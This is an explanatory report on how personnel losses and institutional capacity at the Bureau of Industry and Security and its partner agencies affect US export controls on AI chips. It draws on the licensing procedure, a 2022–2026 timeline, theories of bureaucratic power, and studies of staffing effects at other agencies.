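# How personnel and institutional capacity shape US AI chip export-control policy

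## Who writes, licenses and enforces AI chip export controls

The United States restricts foreign sales of the advanced chips that train and run AI systems, mainly to keep them out of China. A handful of small offices run these controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues the rules, decides on licenses and investigates violations. It has fewer than 600 funded positions for all its work. Reviewers at the departments of State, Defense and Energy give opinions on individual sales, and the National Security Council (NSC) staff at the White House coordinates the departments. Many experienced officials have left since January 2025. In *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, Gibson Dunn lawyers Timura and Toussaint (2026) describe a single year in which longtime BIS officials left, rulemaking slowed and waits for licenses grew.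 These changes happened together, but it is much harder to establish that the departures caused the delays.

### The law and the thresholds

An export control is a legal limit on sending listed goods, software or technology abroad. The seller usually needs a license before shipping. The U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2021), the title that contains the relevant statute, defines exporting broadly enough to include releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States. The government can also control a "reexport" from one foreign country to another, or a change of user within a single foreign country. AI chips are dual-use items, meaning they have both civilian and military applications. Most weapons go through a separate licensing system at the State Department.

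The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the President the authority to control AI chip exports. On the President's behalf, and in consultation with State, Defense and Energy, the Secretary of Commerce keeps a list of controlled items and a list of dangerous foreign parties, and requires licenses. The act has no expiry date. Its predecessor expired in 2001, and *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) describes how the controls then rested on a declared national emergency and powers from a different law.

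Several clauses of the act affect staffing. Congress said in a nonbinding provision that license decisions should generally come within 30 days. It also made it national policy to impose controls only after "full consideration" of their effect on the economy. BIS needs staff both to decide quickly and to study those effects. Because Congress barred any fee for a license application, BIS cannot charge exporters to fund more licensing officers, and the money for staff has to come from Congress.

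BIS carries out the act through the Export Administration Regulations, which include a long technical list of controlled items. The list covers chips whose performance exceeds certain thresholds, regardless of brand or purpose. The chronology in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) shows how much the choice of thresholds matters. In October 2022 BIS brought Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips under control. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market, cutting the speed at which chips exchange data from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, just under the limit. A year later BIS extended the controls to those chips by measuring total processing performance (roughly, how much arithmetic a chip does per second, weighted by the precision of the numbers) and how densely that performance is packed onto the chip. Nvidia responded with another chip for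 China, the H20. The government needs people who understand chip design well enough to choose the right measure and notice when a manufacturer has found a way around it.

The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to items made abroad if they are the direct product of certain US technology or software, or of a factory whose major equipment is itself such a product. Without the rule, the controls would cover only goods made in America, and so would reach few chips. Because of the rule, a company outside the United States may need the US government's permission to sell a foreign-made chip to a customer in China.

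### Who holds the pen

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described how agencies divide this work in its December 2024 report *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*. Commerce alone drafts the chip rules, but other departments contribute technical knowledge. For the 2022 and 2023 rules, BIS drew on Energy Department officials who knew advanced semiconductors and on an advisory committee with members from industry. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget and regulatory office, then circulated the drafts to six other departments. BIS issued all three main rules of those years as "interim final" rules, which the government can enforce before the public comment period ends. BIS gave the risk of stockpiling as one reason. This means outside experts can point out mistakes only after the rule has taken effect.

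Two main branches of BIS handle export controls. Export Administration drafts the rules and decides license applications. Export Enforcement has special agents who investigate violations, and it checks where exported goods end up. In fiscal year 2022, BIS also set up an office for information and communications technology, which deals with foreign threats to American supply chains. This work is separate from export control, but GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) attributes more than half of the bureau's growth in positions since 2013 to that office.

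The NSC staff exerts its influence early, when an administration decides what policy it wants. BIS officials told GAO that they began developing the first chip rule in spring 2022, drawing partly on information the NSC had sent them in January. The National Security Advisor previewed the policy in a speech that September, about three weeks before the rule came out. The NSC staff has no vote under the licensing regulation and does not appear in GAO's table of roles.

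Sometimes the White House's role goes further. When BIS released a new chip rule in November 2026, its press office described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). This is remarkable because Commerce is the department legally responsible for drafting such rules. The statement does not explain why the others wrote it. BIS could have lacked the people to write such a rule by then, but it could equally be that the White House wanted a rule that Commerce's leadership did not, or that Commerce wanted the public to know who was responsible.

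The State Department reviews license applications and tries to persuade allied governments to adopt matching rules. A control that only one country applies is easy to get around. If a Dutch or Japanese firm can sell an equivalent machine, the main effect of an American ban is that American firms lose the sale. The 2018 act therefore requires the President to seek other governments' cooperation, and the United States has negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands over chipmaking equipment. BIS officials also take part in this diplomacy, so losing staff at State weakens it but does not end it.

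### One application from start to finish

Since November 2026, an American company has needed a license to ship servers full of advanced chips to, for example, a Malaysian-owned data center in Malaysia. BIS's regulations on *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* lay out the licensing procedure and set time limits for it.

The company files electronically, and the review period begins when BIS registers the application. BIS then has nine days to check that the company has classified the chips correctly, ask for anything missing, and either decide the case or send it to State, Defense and Energy at the same time. In principle BIS should decide alone whenever it can, and a department may waive its review for whole categories of goods. For the advanced chip rules, BIS has coordinated its license reviews with all three departments.

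Each department has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. Defense is mainly concerned with national security and regional stability, Energy with nuclear proliferation, and State with a broader set of issues that also includes terrorism, human rights and sanctions. A department that recommends denial must give its reasons and cite both the statute and the regulation that support them. A department that misses the deadline is treated as having no objection.

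That default is probably important. If a reviewing office has too few people to read the file in time, its silence counts as consent under the regulation, and the outcome moves toward whatever BIS prefers without anyone having to overrule the office.

If the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee. The chair decides after hearing the recommendations and any information the applicant presents in person; the members do not vote. The regulation sets a 14-day limit for this, while BIS's web page *Operating Committee (OC)* gives 14 days as an average. Reviewing officials told GAO that they have sometimes recommended denial just to get a case to this stage, because more information about the buyer becomes available there.

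A department that loses has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which decides by majority vote within 11 days. The appeal must come from a Senate-confirmed official or someone properly acting in such a post. A dissenting department then has five days to appeal to the Export Administration Review Board, under the Secretary of Commerce. The department's head must sign this appeal, and the board also votes within 11 days. After that, a dissenting department has five more days to take the matter to the President. All the steps add up to exactly 90 days, the overall limit.

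Real cases can take much longer without breaking the rule, because the clock stops while the applicant answers questions. It also stops during a pre-license check, in which BIS verifies that the foreign buyer is genuine, provided officials request the check and report on it promptly. The clock stops too if the license depends on a promise State must request from the Malaysian government about how the buyer will use the chips. If BIS intends to refuse the license, it sends the company a letter explaining why, and the company has 20 days to respond.

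Suppose BIS grants the license on condition that no Chinese company rents the servers. After the chips ship, BIS may carry out a post-shipment verification, an inspection to check whether the goods are where they should be and whether the user is complying with the license. Inspections before and after shipment are both called end-use checks. They depend on access, and the Congressional Research Service notes that BIS has had trouble inspecting licensed buyers in China.

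If an inspection or a tip suggests that chips have been diverted to an unauthorized user or country, Export Enforcement can investigate. BIS can impose fines or revoke the license, but only the Justice Department can prosecute a crime. BIS can also propose adding the buyer to the Entity List, its list of foreign parties to whom exports need a license that officials often refuse. Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, in some cases, Treasury decide whether to add the buyer. According to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, a copy of the regulation, they add a name by majority vote but need unanimity to remove one, so a single department can block a removal.

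### Content, enforcement and capacity

The Malaysian example involves both the content of a control and its enforcement, which are worth distinguishing. The content is what the control restricts, for whom and by what test. Enforcement is what the government does to make people obey it. Nvidia's sales of the A800 in China were legal because of a gap in the content, so more inspectors would not have prevented them. A smuggler who lies about a buyer's identity exploits weak enforcement, and a better threshold would not stop that.

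Licensing falls between the two, because if officials judge applications case by case, they can change policy by changing what they approve, without changing the text. An agency can also nullify a rule in practice by not enforcing it. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI diffusion rule, a January 2025 rule that would have governed AI chip exports worldwide, but did not formally remove it until November 2026. Law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the period in between as uncertain, since parts of the rule had restated older guidance and nobody could be sure which parts still applied.

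Institutional capacity, an office's ability to do its job, consists of headcount, expertise and the authority to act. To review license applications, an office needs enough people to answer within 30 days, someone who understands the chips and the law well enough to write an objection that will stand, and an official of the right rank to sign any appeal. An otherwise fully staffed office may be unable to appeal if the senior post is empty and nobody is properly acting in it.

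Turnover is the share of an office's staff who leave in a given period, whether or not anyone replaces them. If ten licensing officers retire and ten recruits replace them, headcount stays the same, but much of the expertise is lost. The loss may be large at BIS, where, as Timura and Toussaint point out, many career staff (civil servants who stay on when the president changes) had served for decades.

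### The main decisions, October 2022 to November 2026

- October 2022: BIS issues the first controls on advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them.
- January 2023: BIS extends the controls to Macau.
- October 2023: BIS revises the performance tests and catches the A800 and H800.
- October 2024: BIS opens its program for pre-approved buyers to data centers worldwide.
- December 2024: BIS restricts high-bandwidth memory for China and adds 140 parties to the Entity List.
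- January 2025: BIS publishes the AI diffusion rule.
- April 2025: Nvidia discloses that it needs a license to sell the H20 in China.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI diffusion rule.
- August 2025: BIS approves H20 sales to China, on terms that give the government 15% of the proceeds.
- September 2025: BIS extends Entity List restrictions to companies that listed parties own by half or more (the "affiliates rule").
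- November 2025: BIS suspends the affiliates rule for a year after trade talks with China.
- January 2026: BIS moves China sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 from presumed denial to case-by-case review.
- May 2026: BIS confirms that sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere need a license, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).
- November 2026: BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts remote use of chips by Chinese companies, adds license requirements for five countries and formally rescinds the AI diffusion rule.

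### Which way the influence runs

Several of the later entries coincide with the departures at BIS, but the loss of experts may not have caused them. Timura and Toussaint expect BIS to go on publishing simpler rules "by choice or necessity". The office may be unable to write complicated rules without its specialists, or a president who dislikes such rules may see no need for the specialists and let them go.

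The two accounts have different implications. If lost capacity is causing the damage, some of it should fall where the administration did not want it, such as on sales to friendly countries that the White House was trying to promote. If policy came first, staff losses should be concentrated in offices whose work the president had already rejected, and the rules should change in the direction he wanted even where the staff stayed.

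The evidence includes theories of how staffing gives agencies power, quasi-experiments in other agencies, interviews with people who worked on the chip rules, comparisons of the periods before and after the 2025 cuts, audits, licensing statistics, enforcement records, and the text of the rules. None of it is decisive alone, and interpreting any of it requires asking whether staffing changes policy or policy changes staffing.

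## Theories of how staffing gives agencies power

Theories of how staffing affects an agency's power come mostly from political scientists who study American government, and few were developed to explain export controls. Some explain how staff give an office influence over policy, and others explain why a president might want an office to have less influence. Applying them to AI chips requires inference, and some apply better than others.

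### Bargaining among departments

In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Allison (1968) objected to treating a government as one rational decision-maker. He explained the American blockade of Cuba in 1962 in three ways: as a strategic choice by a unified state, as the output of large organizations following their routines, and as the result of bargaining among officials. In the bargaining model, officials want different things, largely because of the jobs they hold, and the resulting policy may be one that none of them would have chosen. Their power comes from formal authority, the backing of a department, expertise and skill, and from whether others think they have these things. Established procedures determine who takes part and when.

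The discovery of the Soviet missiles shows how much one person's absence can matter. In August 1962 the CIA director, John McCone, suspected that the Soviet Union was bringing offensive missiles into Cuba. He then left on his honeymoon, and his deputy was reluctant to share his telegrams outside the agency. In September a committee decided against flights over western Cuba because it was worried about losing a spy plane. It reversed that decision on October 4, after McCone had returned to Washington, and a plane photographed the missiles ten days later. New intelligence had also come in by then, so his absence doesn't fully explain the delay.

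Interagency review of chip licenses is the kind of procedure the bargaining model describes, with fixed participants and deadlines. If the State Department loses most of its reviewers, decisions should move toward what Commerce, Defense and Energy want, especially since a department that misses a deadline is treated as consenting. But the model would be of little use here if licensing outcomes stayed the same after a department lost its reviewers. That could easily happen under a president who decides chip policy personally, because every department might then recommend what the president wants.

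### Reputation and control over networks

Daniel Carpenter's 2001 history of the Agriculture, Interior and Post Office departments describes a slower way for staff to gain influence. Agencies with a reputation for competence won enough trust to start new programs without explicit approval from Congress. Carpenter later argued that the Food and Drug Administration's handling of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, helped it earn a reputation for scientific competence and, over time, some independence from politicians.

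Under Carpenter's theory, a bureau whose specialists leave keeps its legal powers, but other people stop deferring to it. The White House might then ask someone else to draft the rules. BIS's statement that the Treasury Department and the NSC wrote its November 2026 rule fits that prediction, but the White House might also have distrusted Commerce for unrelated reasons. The order of events would help distinguish these explanations. If the White House took over the drafting while BIS still had its specialists and its good reputation, Carpenter's theory can't explain the change. Reputations also take time to fade, so the theory predicts little effect in the first months after people leave.

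In their 2019 work on "weaponized interdependence", Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that a state can coerce other countries if it controls a hub in a global network, such as the messaging system that banks use for international payments. The state can watch what passes through the hub or cut an adversary off. It also needs domestic institutions with the legal authority and the ability to use the hub in these ways.

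The United States has a hub in advanced chips because much of the world's chip production depends on American designs, software and equipment. The foreign direct product rule provides much of the legal authority to use it, but BIS could lack the capacity to work out which buyer in Malaysia is a front for somebody else. An understaffed BIS could still cut off a whole country but would struggle to cut off particular users inside it, so its controls should become less targeted or let more chips through. The main reason to doubt this is that only a few companies make the most advanced chips, and they have a lot to lose by breaking the law, so they might do most of the screening themselves. If diversion stayed low while BIS shrank, government institutions would matter less than Farrell and Newman's theory implies.

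### Errors and delegation

Politicians may give a weak agency fewer new tasks because they expect it to do them badly and, as Huber and McCarty argue in *Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance*, because it is harder to control.

In one model, a legislature passes a law that sets upper and lower limits on policy, and the president can veto it. An official then aims at some policy, but the outcome misses by a random error, which can be larger when the agency has less capacity. Politicians can observe the outcome but not what the official was aiming for. If the outcome falls outside the limits, they may catch and punish the official, even if the official was trying to comply.

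In the model, doubling the size of a miss quadruples the loss to everyone. If the largest possible error is Ω, the average loss from error alone is Ω²/6. Because of this loss, which Huber and McCarty call the efficiency effect, even a law that everyone likes may not be worth passing if the agency will carry it out badly.

The compliance effect works through officials' incentives. A competent official who moves away from the legal limits toward a policy they prefer becomes much more likely to be punished. An official in a chaotic agency may end up outside the limits whatever they do, so trying to comply protects them less, and they have more reason to aim for the policy they prefer. When the expected punishment is fairly small, the furthest that any law can pull officials from their preferred policy is inversely proportional to Ω, the size of the largest error, so doubling Ω halves that distance.

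Politicians pass fewer new laws when bureaucratic capacity is low, and those they do pass have to leave officials more leeway. A related article, *Bureaucratic capacity, delegation, and political reform* (2004), adds that politicians in places with weak bureaucracies can get trapped, because they have little incentive to reform the bureaucracy or the courts. The model of lawmaking doesn't include companies, but an exporter could face a similar problem. If BIS punished honest mistakes and missed deliberate smuggling, careful compliance would protect a company less.

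The theory predicts that a depleted BIS will issue fewer new AI chip controls, even when Congress and the president both want them, and that the laws that do pass will give it looser instructions. The theory would be wrong if Congress gave a weakened BIS narrow, detailed mandates and the bureau carried them out accurately. It fits new legislation better than it fits most chip rules, which BIS issues under broad powers Congress granted in 2018. A president faces a similar choice when deciding what to ask of BIS, but can issue a new instruction without persuading Congress.

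Huber and McCarty offer historical evidence that is suggestive at best. Congress made an average of 240 changes to the U.S. Code per two-year term in the decade before the 1883 civil service reform, and around 340 in the decade after. But merit rules covered only about 20% of federal workers ten years after the reform, and Huber and McCarty warn against treating the pattern as proof of causation. They also assume that officials know no more than politicians about which policies will work, which is hard to believe in the case of chip controls.

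### When officials bother to learn

*Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty 2007) starts from the effort it takes officials to become experts. Much of what they learn, such as how an agency keeps its records or how its policy process works, is worth less in another job. Officials make this effort early and may later lose their jobs or see their knowledge serve a policy they dislike, so they may decide not to learn.

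The model has two types of official: "zealots", who care about policy, and "slackers", who care only about material rewards. Outside jobs pay more than government, and the legislature cannot offer bonuses for expertise, but it can offer discretion, the freedom to choose policy within limits. Only zealots value that freedom, so only they learn the subject and stay. The more secure their jobs are, the more effort they will put into learning, because they will have longer to use what they learn. Job security does not help without discretion, because a zealot who cannot influence policy gains nothing by staying.

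In an example with invented numbers, learning how chip controls work takes an official 10 units of effort and brings influence worth 4 units a year. The official has to stay two and a half years to break even, and someone who expects to leave sooner will not learn the subject. If an official would like to stay four years but sees a 50% chance of dismissal after one, the expected stay is two and a half years, so learning is only just worth the effort. Reducing officials' influence also weakens their incentive to learn, as reducing their job security does. If the influence is worth only 2 units a year, breaking even takes five years.

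If this theory is right, job insecurity at BIS would reduce expertise even among the people who stay, and headcount figures would not show it. New recruits would avoid the hardest technical subjects. Evidence that staff kept building chip expertise through a long period of dismissals and shrinking influence would count against the theory.

Gailmard and Patty say their results hold even if part of an official's expertise is useful elsewhere, as long as it does not raise outside pay so much that slackers want it too. That assumption may fail at BIS, because export-control knowledge is valuable to law firms and chip companies. An official with no interest in policy might learn the rules just to leave and sell that knowledge. Job insecurity would then discourage learning less and speed up departures more.

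### Why presidents centralize and politicize

Presidents may prefer politically responsive staff to the most expert staff they can get. Terry Moe's 1985 essay "The Politicized Presidency" argued that a president is mainly a politician, and cares less about effectiveness for its own sake than about having staff who respond to political needs. Moe called this quality "responsive competence", in contrast to the "neutral competence" of a career service that works equally well for any president. Presidents seek responsive competence by moving decisions into the White House (centralizing) and by putting their own appointees in charge of agencies (politicizing).

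In *Staffing Alone*, Lewis (2005) argues that appointees are more likely to share the president's views, but too many of them can drive out people who know the work. He lists four ways to politicize an agency: turn a career post into an appointed one, add appointees above the existing staff, reorganize, or lay people off. Layoffs can do more damage than the loss of the laid-off staff alone. The least experienced staff usually go first, and the people who remain move down into unfamiliar jobs, often with more work for the same pay, and some of them then leave too.

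Lewis tested the theory using White House agency data from 1988 to 2004. When the presidency changed party, appointees made up a larger share of staff from the second year of the term onward. Presidents also seemed to add fewer appointees when private-sector wages rose, perhaps because they were more worried about losing career staff. Lewis did not find that agencies with complex work had fewer appointees. The White House science office had the highest average share, at 26%, compared with 5% at the budget office. The main results cover only six agencies and one Democratic president, and Lewis says they are sensitive to changes in the statistical method.

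In another paper, *Where do Presidents Politicize?*, Lewis finds that presidents are less likely to politicize agencies with complex or technical tasks, and more likely to politicize agencies that disagree with them or are central to their agenda. It's hard to know what to expect for BIS, whose work is highly technical but, in recent years, also close to the center of the president's agenda.

Moe's theory predicts that presidents of either party who distrust the career staff will move chip policy into the White House or hand it to loyal appointees, and that policy will then follow their wishes more closely. Lewis (2009), in *Revisiting the Administrative Presidency*, argues instead that presidents often create appointed posts to reward supporters, and that politicization can make agencies harder to control. If chip policy became more erratic after the White House took charge, and kept producing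 results the president did not want, that would support Lewis over Moe.

In *Control without Confirmation*, Kinane (2021) studied vacancies in 15 departments from 1977 to 2016 and argues that presidents sometimes choose to leave a post empty or fill it with a temporary official, depending on their priorities. In chip licensing, a department could lose its right to appeal if a senior post is empty.

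### The case for political control

Not every loss of career staff is damage, because voters elect the president but not licensing officers. The Constitution gives the executive power to the president, and supporters of the "unitary executive" theory conclude that the president must be able to direct everyone who exercises it. The Supreme Court said in a 2021 case that presidents must be able to remove officers who have "different views of policy" (quoted in Bednar, 2025, *Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity*). Some judges would extend this principle to all employees of the executive branch. If a president promised to allow more or fewer chip sales abroad, and career officials can stall until that president leaves office, the election changes policy less than voters had a right to expect.

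Expertise makes this problem worse. Suppose BIS specialists tell the president that raising a performance threshold would let China buy chips with serious military uses. The president cannot easily check whether this advice is sound engineering or partly reflects the specialists' own views about China, and the specialists may not be able to tell either. People who have spent a career restricting technology probably believe in restricting it. In Gailmard and Patty's model, the officials who become experts are the ones with strong views. A legislature therefore cannot have neutral experts and must choose between experts who pursue their own preferences and clerks who know little and do as they are told.

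They also find that the clerks are sometimes the better choice, for example when the subject involves little uncertainty or when officials disagree too strongly with the legislature. A president might reasonably decide that this describes part of BIS, and accept some loss of expertise to get the policy that voters chose.

Bednar replies that presidents need capacity to use their control. He finds that low-capacity agencies complete fewer rules even when presidents control them firmly. Presidents who want less regulation also need capacity, because repealing a rule takes staff and procedure. BIS took 18 months to formally rescind the AI diffusion rule after announcing that it would not enforce it. But the announcement gave the administration most of what it wanted right away, and BIS avoids some of the usual procedure by issuing interim final rules, so Bednar's argument is probably weaker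 for export controls than for, say, environmental regulation.

The argument for political control seems right about who should set policy. It is less persuasive as a reason to dismiss specialists who would have followed instructions, since the president loses their knowledge and gains nothing. How often that happens depends on whether staff were really resisting and whether the president could have overruled them without dismissing them.

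### Policy change as the cause of staff losses

Under the reverse-causation hypothesis, a president first rejects a policy and then shrinks the office responsible for it because of that disagreement, and the policy would have changed in the same way if everyone in the office had stayed. If so, staff losses and policy changes will occur together even though the losses don't affect the policy.

The first claim has precedents. According to Lewis, President Kennedy distrusted the NSC system Eisenhower had built and began dismantling it, "perhaps to his detriment". Reagan was suspicious of the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, because of its mission. He cut its staff and added political appointees. In both cases, the president disagreed with the office before making the cuts.

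The second claim is harder to establish, because a president may cut staff as a way of changing policy. Legal scholars Jody Freeman and Sharon Jacobs, writing in Lawfare, call this "structural deregulation". Repealing a rule takes time and courts can review it, while wearing down an agency's staff and expertise can be quick and is hard to challenge or reverse. In this case, the president's views lead to the staff losses, which then cause some of the policy change. If the same president had to restore all the lost positions, policy would not change under the reverse-causation hypothesis, but some of the old policy would return if the cuts had been the means of changing it.

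The theories disagree about whether a president would ever want a weaker agency. In Huber and McCarty's model, politicians always prefer capable officials, even ones from the other party, because capable officials make it easier to strike bargains that benefit both sides. But that model is about whether to pass new laws, whereas BIS already has broad powers, and a president who dislikes how it might use them has less reason to keep it strong. Bednar cites Annie Benn's unpublished theory that presidents who want a smaller government have an incentive to undermine capacity, partly because of elections. A weakened agency would also limit what the next president can do.

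Export controls help to test these ideas because understaffing affects them differently from most regulation. A factory can usually keep operating while its regulator falls behind, but a company that needs an export license cannot ship until it gets one. Fewer licensing officers in BIS's Export Administration should therefore slow sales, so a president who wanted to sell more chips would have no policy reason to cut them. The same president might welcome fewer reviewers at State, Defense and Energy, who can object to sales, or fewer investigators in Export Enforcement. Heavy staff losses in Export Administration under such a president would be hard to explain as a deliberate attack on a policy.

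A change in policy could also lead staff to leave on their own. In research that Bednar quotes, Mark Richardson argues that civil servants who care about policy have more reason to quit when they lose influence over it. Specialists who had spent years building the chip controls might resign because a new president had abandoned their approach, even if that president wanted them to stay and process licenses. The policy change would then have caused the staff losses that delayed licensing.

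## Quasi-experiments on staffing and turnover in other agencies

Nobody has yet isolated the effect of staffing on AI chip controls. Ideally, a researcher would compare many similar offices, some of which lost staff for reasons unrelated to chips, but there is only one BIS. It has issued only a handful of major chip rules since 2022, and its staff, leaders and instructions have often changed at the same time. Licensing produces many more decisions, but the 2018 export-control act generally keeps the details of license applications confidential, so outsiders mostly see totals. A researcher with access to BIS's files could follow individual licensing officers as their caseloads rose and fell.

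Researchers have studied staffing and turnover at other agencies. The best studies are quasi-experiments, which rely on a rule or event that changed staffing, or the time staff had, for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Others are careful correlational studies. All of them concern work quite unlike export licensing, and some of their results would carry over to BIS more easily than others.

### Less time for each case

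When a US patent examiner moves up a pay grade, the Patent Office expects them to review each application in 10 to 15% less time. An examiner of AI patents has about 45 hours per application at the lowest grade studied and 23 at the highest. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) uses these promotions to test whether examiners approve more applications when they have less time. The study followed about 9,000 examiners through nearly 1.2 million applications and compared each examiner's decisions across pay grades, so the results do not depend on some examiners being naturally more lenient. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so promoted examiners are unlikely to have received easier cases.

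Examiners granted 68% of applications. The same examiner's grant rate was 18.6 percentage points higher at the top grade than at the bottom one, or 10.3 points higher after Frakes and Wasserman accounted for years of experience. The extra patents were probably weaker. Among patents whose inventors also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices spend more on each application, those granted by top-grade examiners were 7 points less likely to win approval from both offices. Promoted examiners also relied less on rejections for obviousness, which take especially long because the examiner has to piece together several earlier inventions.

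Promotion to senior levels also lets examiners sign off on some or all of their own decisions, so they might be putting in less effort under lighter supervision. Frakes and Wasserman doubt this, because grant rates also rise at earlier promotions that bring no new signing authority. They concede that supervisors may informally check promoted examiners less.

Frakes and Wasserman say their findings challenge the belief that the Patent Office must keep its examiners longer to improve quality, since examiners who stay are promoted and then get less time for each application. But among examiners who remained at one grade for years, grant rates eventually fell, perhaps because they learned to write better objections. If so, losing a veteran would do the most harm when the files go to someone who knows less and gets no extra time.

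A lack of time favors approval mainly because an examiner must by law grant an application unless they can give a good reason to reject it. Reviewers at State, Defense and Energy face a similar default, since silence counts as consent and an objection takes work to justify. They are therefore likely to object less often when they are short of time.

At BIS, by contrast, an unfinished application stays pending instead of becoming a license, so a lack of time among licensing officers should show up first as delay. Where BIS policy presumes denial, as it did for sales of H200-class chips to China before January 2026, a rushed officer might even lean toward refusal. But refusing also takes work, because BIS has to justify it to the company.

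### More reviewers and faster reviews

Evidence that staff numbers affect speed comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve new drugs before companies can sell them. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003), in *Approval Times for New Drugs*, studied 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000 and found that review times shortened by 3.3 months for every 100 additional staff. The estimate ranges from about 2.4 to 6 months depending on the statistical model, according to Carpenter's technical notes on the study, *Commands and Estimates for D. Carpenter, M. Chernew, D. G. Smith*. The FDA's drug center had around 1,300 staff on average in these models, and a typical review took about two years, so roughly 8% more staff went with reviews about one-seventh shorter.

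This is a correlation over time in one agency. Carpenter acknowledges that the analysis cannot separate staffing from other changes at the FDA in those years as an experiment would, though the models allow for a steady trend and for differences among companies and diseases. One alternative explanation is a 1992 law that set deadlines for the FDA and made drug companies pay fees. But review staff had already been growing rapidly for about five years, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA "has no impact on approval times"* (2003), and the researchers credited that growth rather than any feature of the law.

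BIS is much smaller than the FDA's drug center, so applying the 3.3-month figure to it would be a mistake. More staff would still probably speed up licensing, but only if applications spend most of their time waiting for BIS rather than for other agencies, such as the Defense Department.

The FDA study also provides little evidence about the effects of cuts, because the number of drug reviewers rose steadily from 1980 to 1998. BIS could slow down more than the FDA sped up from a similar change in headcount if the people who leave are the ones who know how to handle difficult cases. It could also slow down less if managers drop other work to protect licensing.

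### Decisions just before a deadline

Under the 1992 law, the FDA had six months to review "priority" drugs and twelve months for most others, which became ten months after 1997. It could lose fee revenue if it missed too many deadlines. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, examined the timing of 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in month six as in month four. By month eight, the approval rate had fallen to about a twelfth of its month-six level. For standard drugs, the peak in approvals moved from the twelfth month to the tenth when the deadline did, which is hard to explain by anything other than the deadline.

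The evidence is less clear on whether approvals just before a deadline are worse. Among 337 drugs from after the law took effect, Carpenter and colleagues found that those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a severe "black-box" safety warning. Their odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high, but that estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% range of about 1.5 to 32 implied by its standard error. Drugs approved near a deadline may also differ from the others in ways the data do not capture.

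In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reply that the data contain clear errors and the analysis omits obvious alternative explanations. After correcting for both, they find no robust or statistically significant link with safety. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had a stake in the result, but that doesn't make the corrections wrong. Carpenter had already revised an earlier study in 2008 after the FDA pointed out mistakes. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, in the revised figures, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near deadlines had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others.

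Some independent evidence supports the link. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays, and that drugs approved during these surges have more adverse effects. In a data set covering the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.64% of approvals came in December, more than twice what an even spread would give. Deadlines clearly affect when regulators decide and plausibly affect how well they decide, but the size of the second effect is uncertain.

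For export licenses, the deadline should matter most to the reviewing departments, since BIS has no fee revenue at stake and its own deadline is often suspended. If a department has too few reviewers, its recommendations should cluster near day 30, and some may be based on a shallow reading of the file.

Testing the quality of licensing decisions would require some later sign of a mistake, such as a failed end-use check or evidence of diversion. These signs are harder to get than the side-effect reports that drug companies and doctors send to the FDA, because smugglers try to hide what happened to a chip. BIS could therefore approve worse licenses and cut the investigators who might have found the errors without any deterioration appearing in its records.

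### Political turnover and staff departures

*Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) has the cleanest research design of these studies. It uses regression discontinuity to compare Brazilian municipalities where the mayor's party narrowly lost an election with those where it narrowly won. Very close results are partly luck, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. Where the party changed, municipalities replaced more staff, including in jobs below management level. Test scores in schools run by these municipalities were a modest 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower, while other local schools showed no effect.

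Akhtari and colleagues found no sign of manipulation in the vote margins around the cutoff. Gallegos (2023), in *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, reproduced the main results with minor computational differences. The comparison with schools outside municipal control rules out causes that affect a whole town, such as a local recession. But a new party also brings its own policies and priorities for schools, so the comparison can't show that replacing staff was the only thing that lowered scores.

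Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco found in *Political Turnover and Bureaucratic Disruption* that municipal bureaucracies grew under a new party, so a municipality could have more workers and worse schools. The share of new employees was 11 percentage points higher than where the same party stayed in power.

At BIS, this would be a reason not to assume that refilling positions restores capacity. The comparison is weaker for the period while the jobs are vacant. It also assumes that politics influences staffing at BIS as much as in a Brazilian town hall, although American career staff have had stronger legal protection.

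Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2021), in *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government*, studied whether protected staff choose to leave when the president changes. According to NBER's *Bureaucratic 'Churn' after Presidential Elections*, they used records of 3.5 million employees from 1988 to 2011, covering four presidential transitions. Turnover barely changed across most of the workforce. Among senior career officials, however, Bolton and colleagues estimate that political factors raised turnover by 30.9% in some agencies during a president's first three years. If ten in a hundred would have left anyway, about thirteen would leave with that increase. The effect was strongest in agencies whose views differed from the president's.

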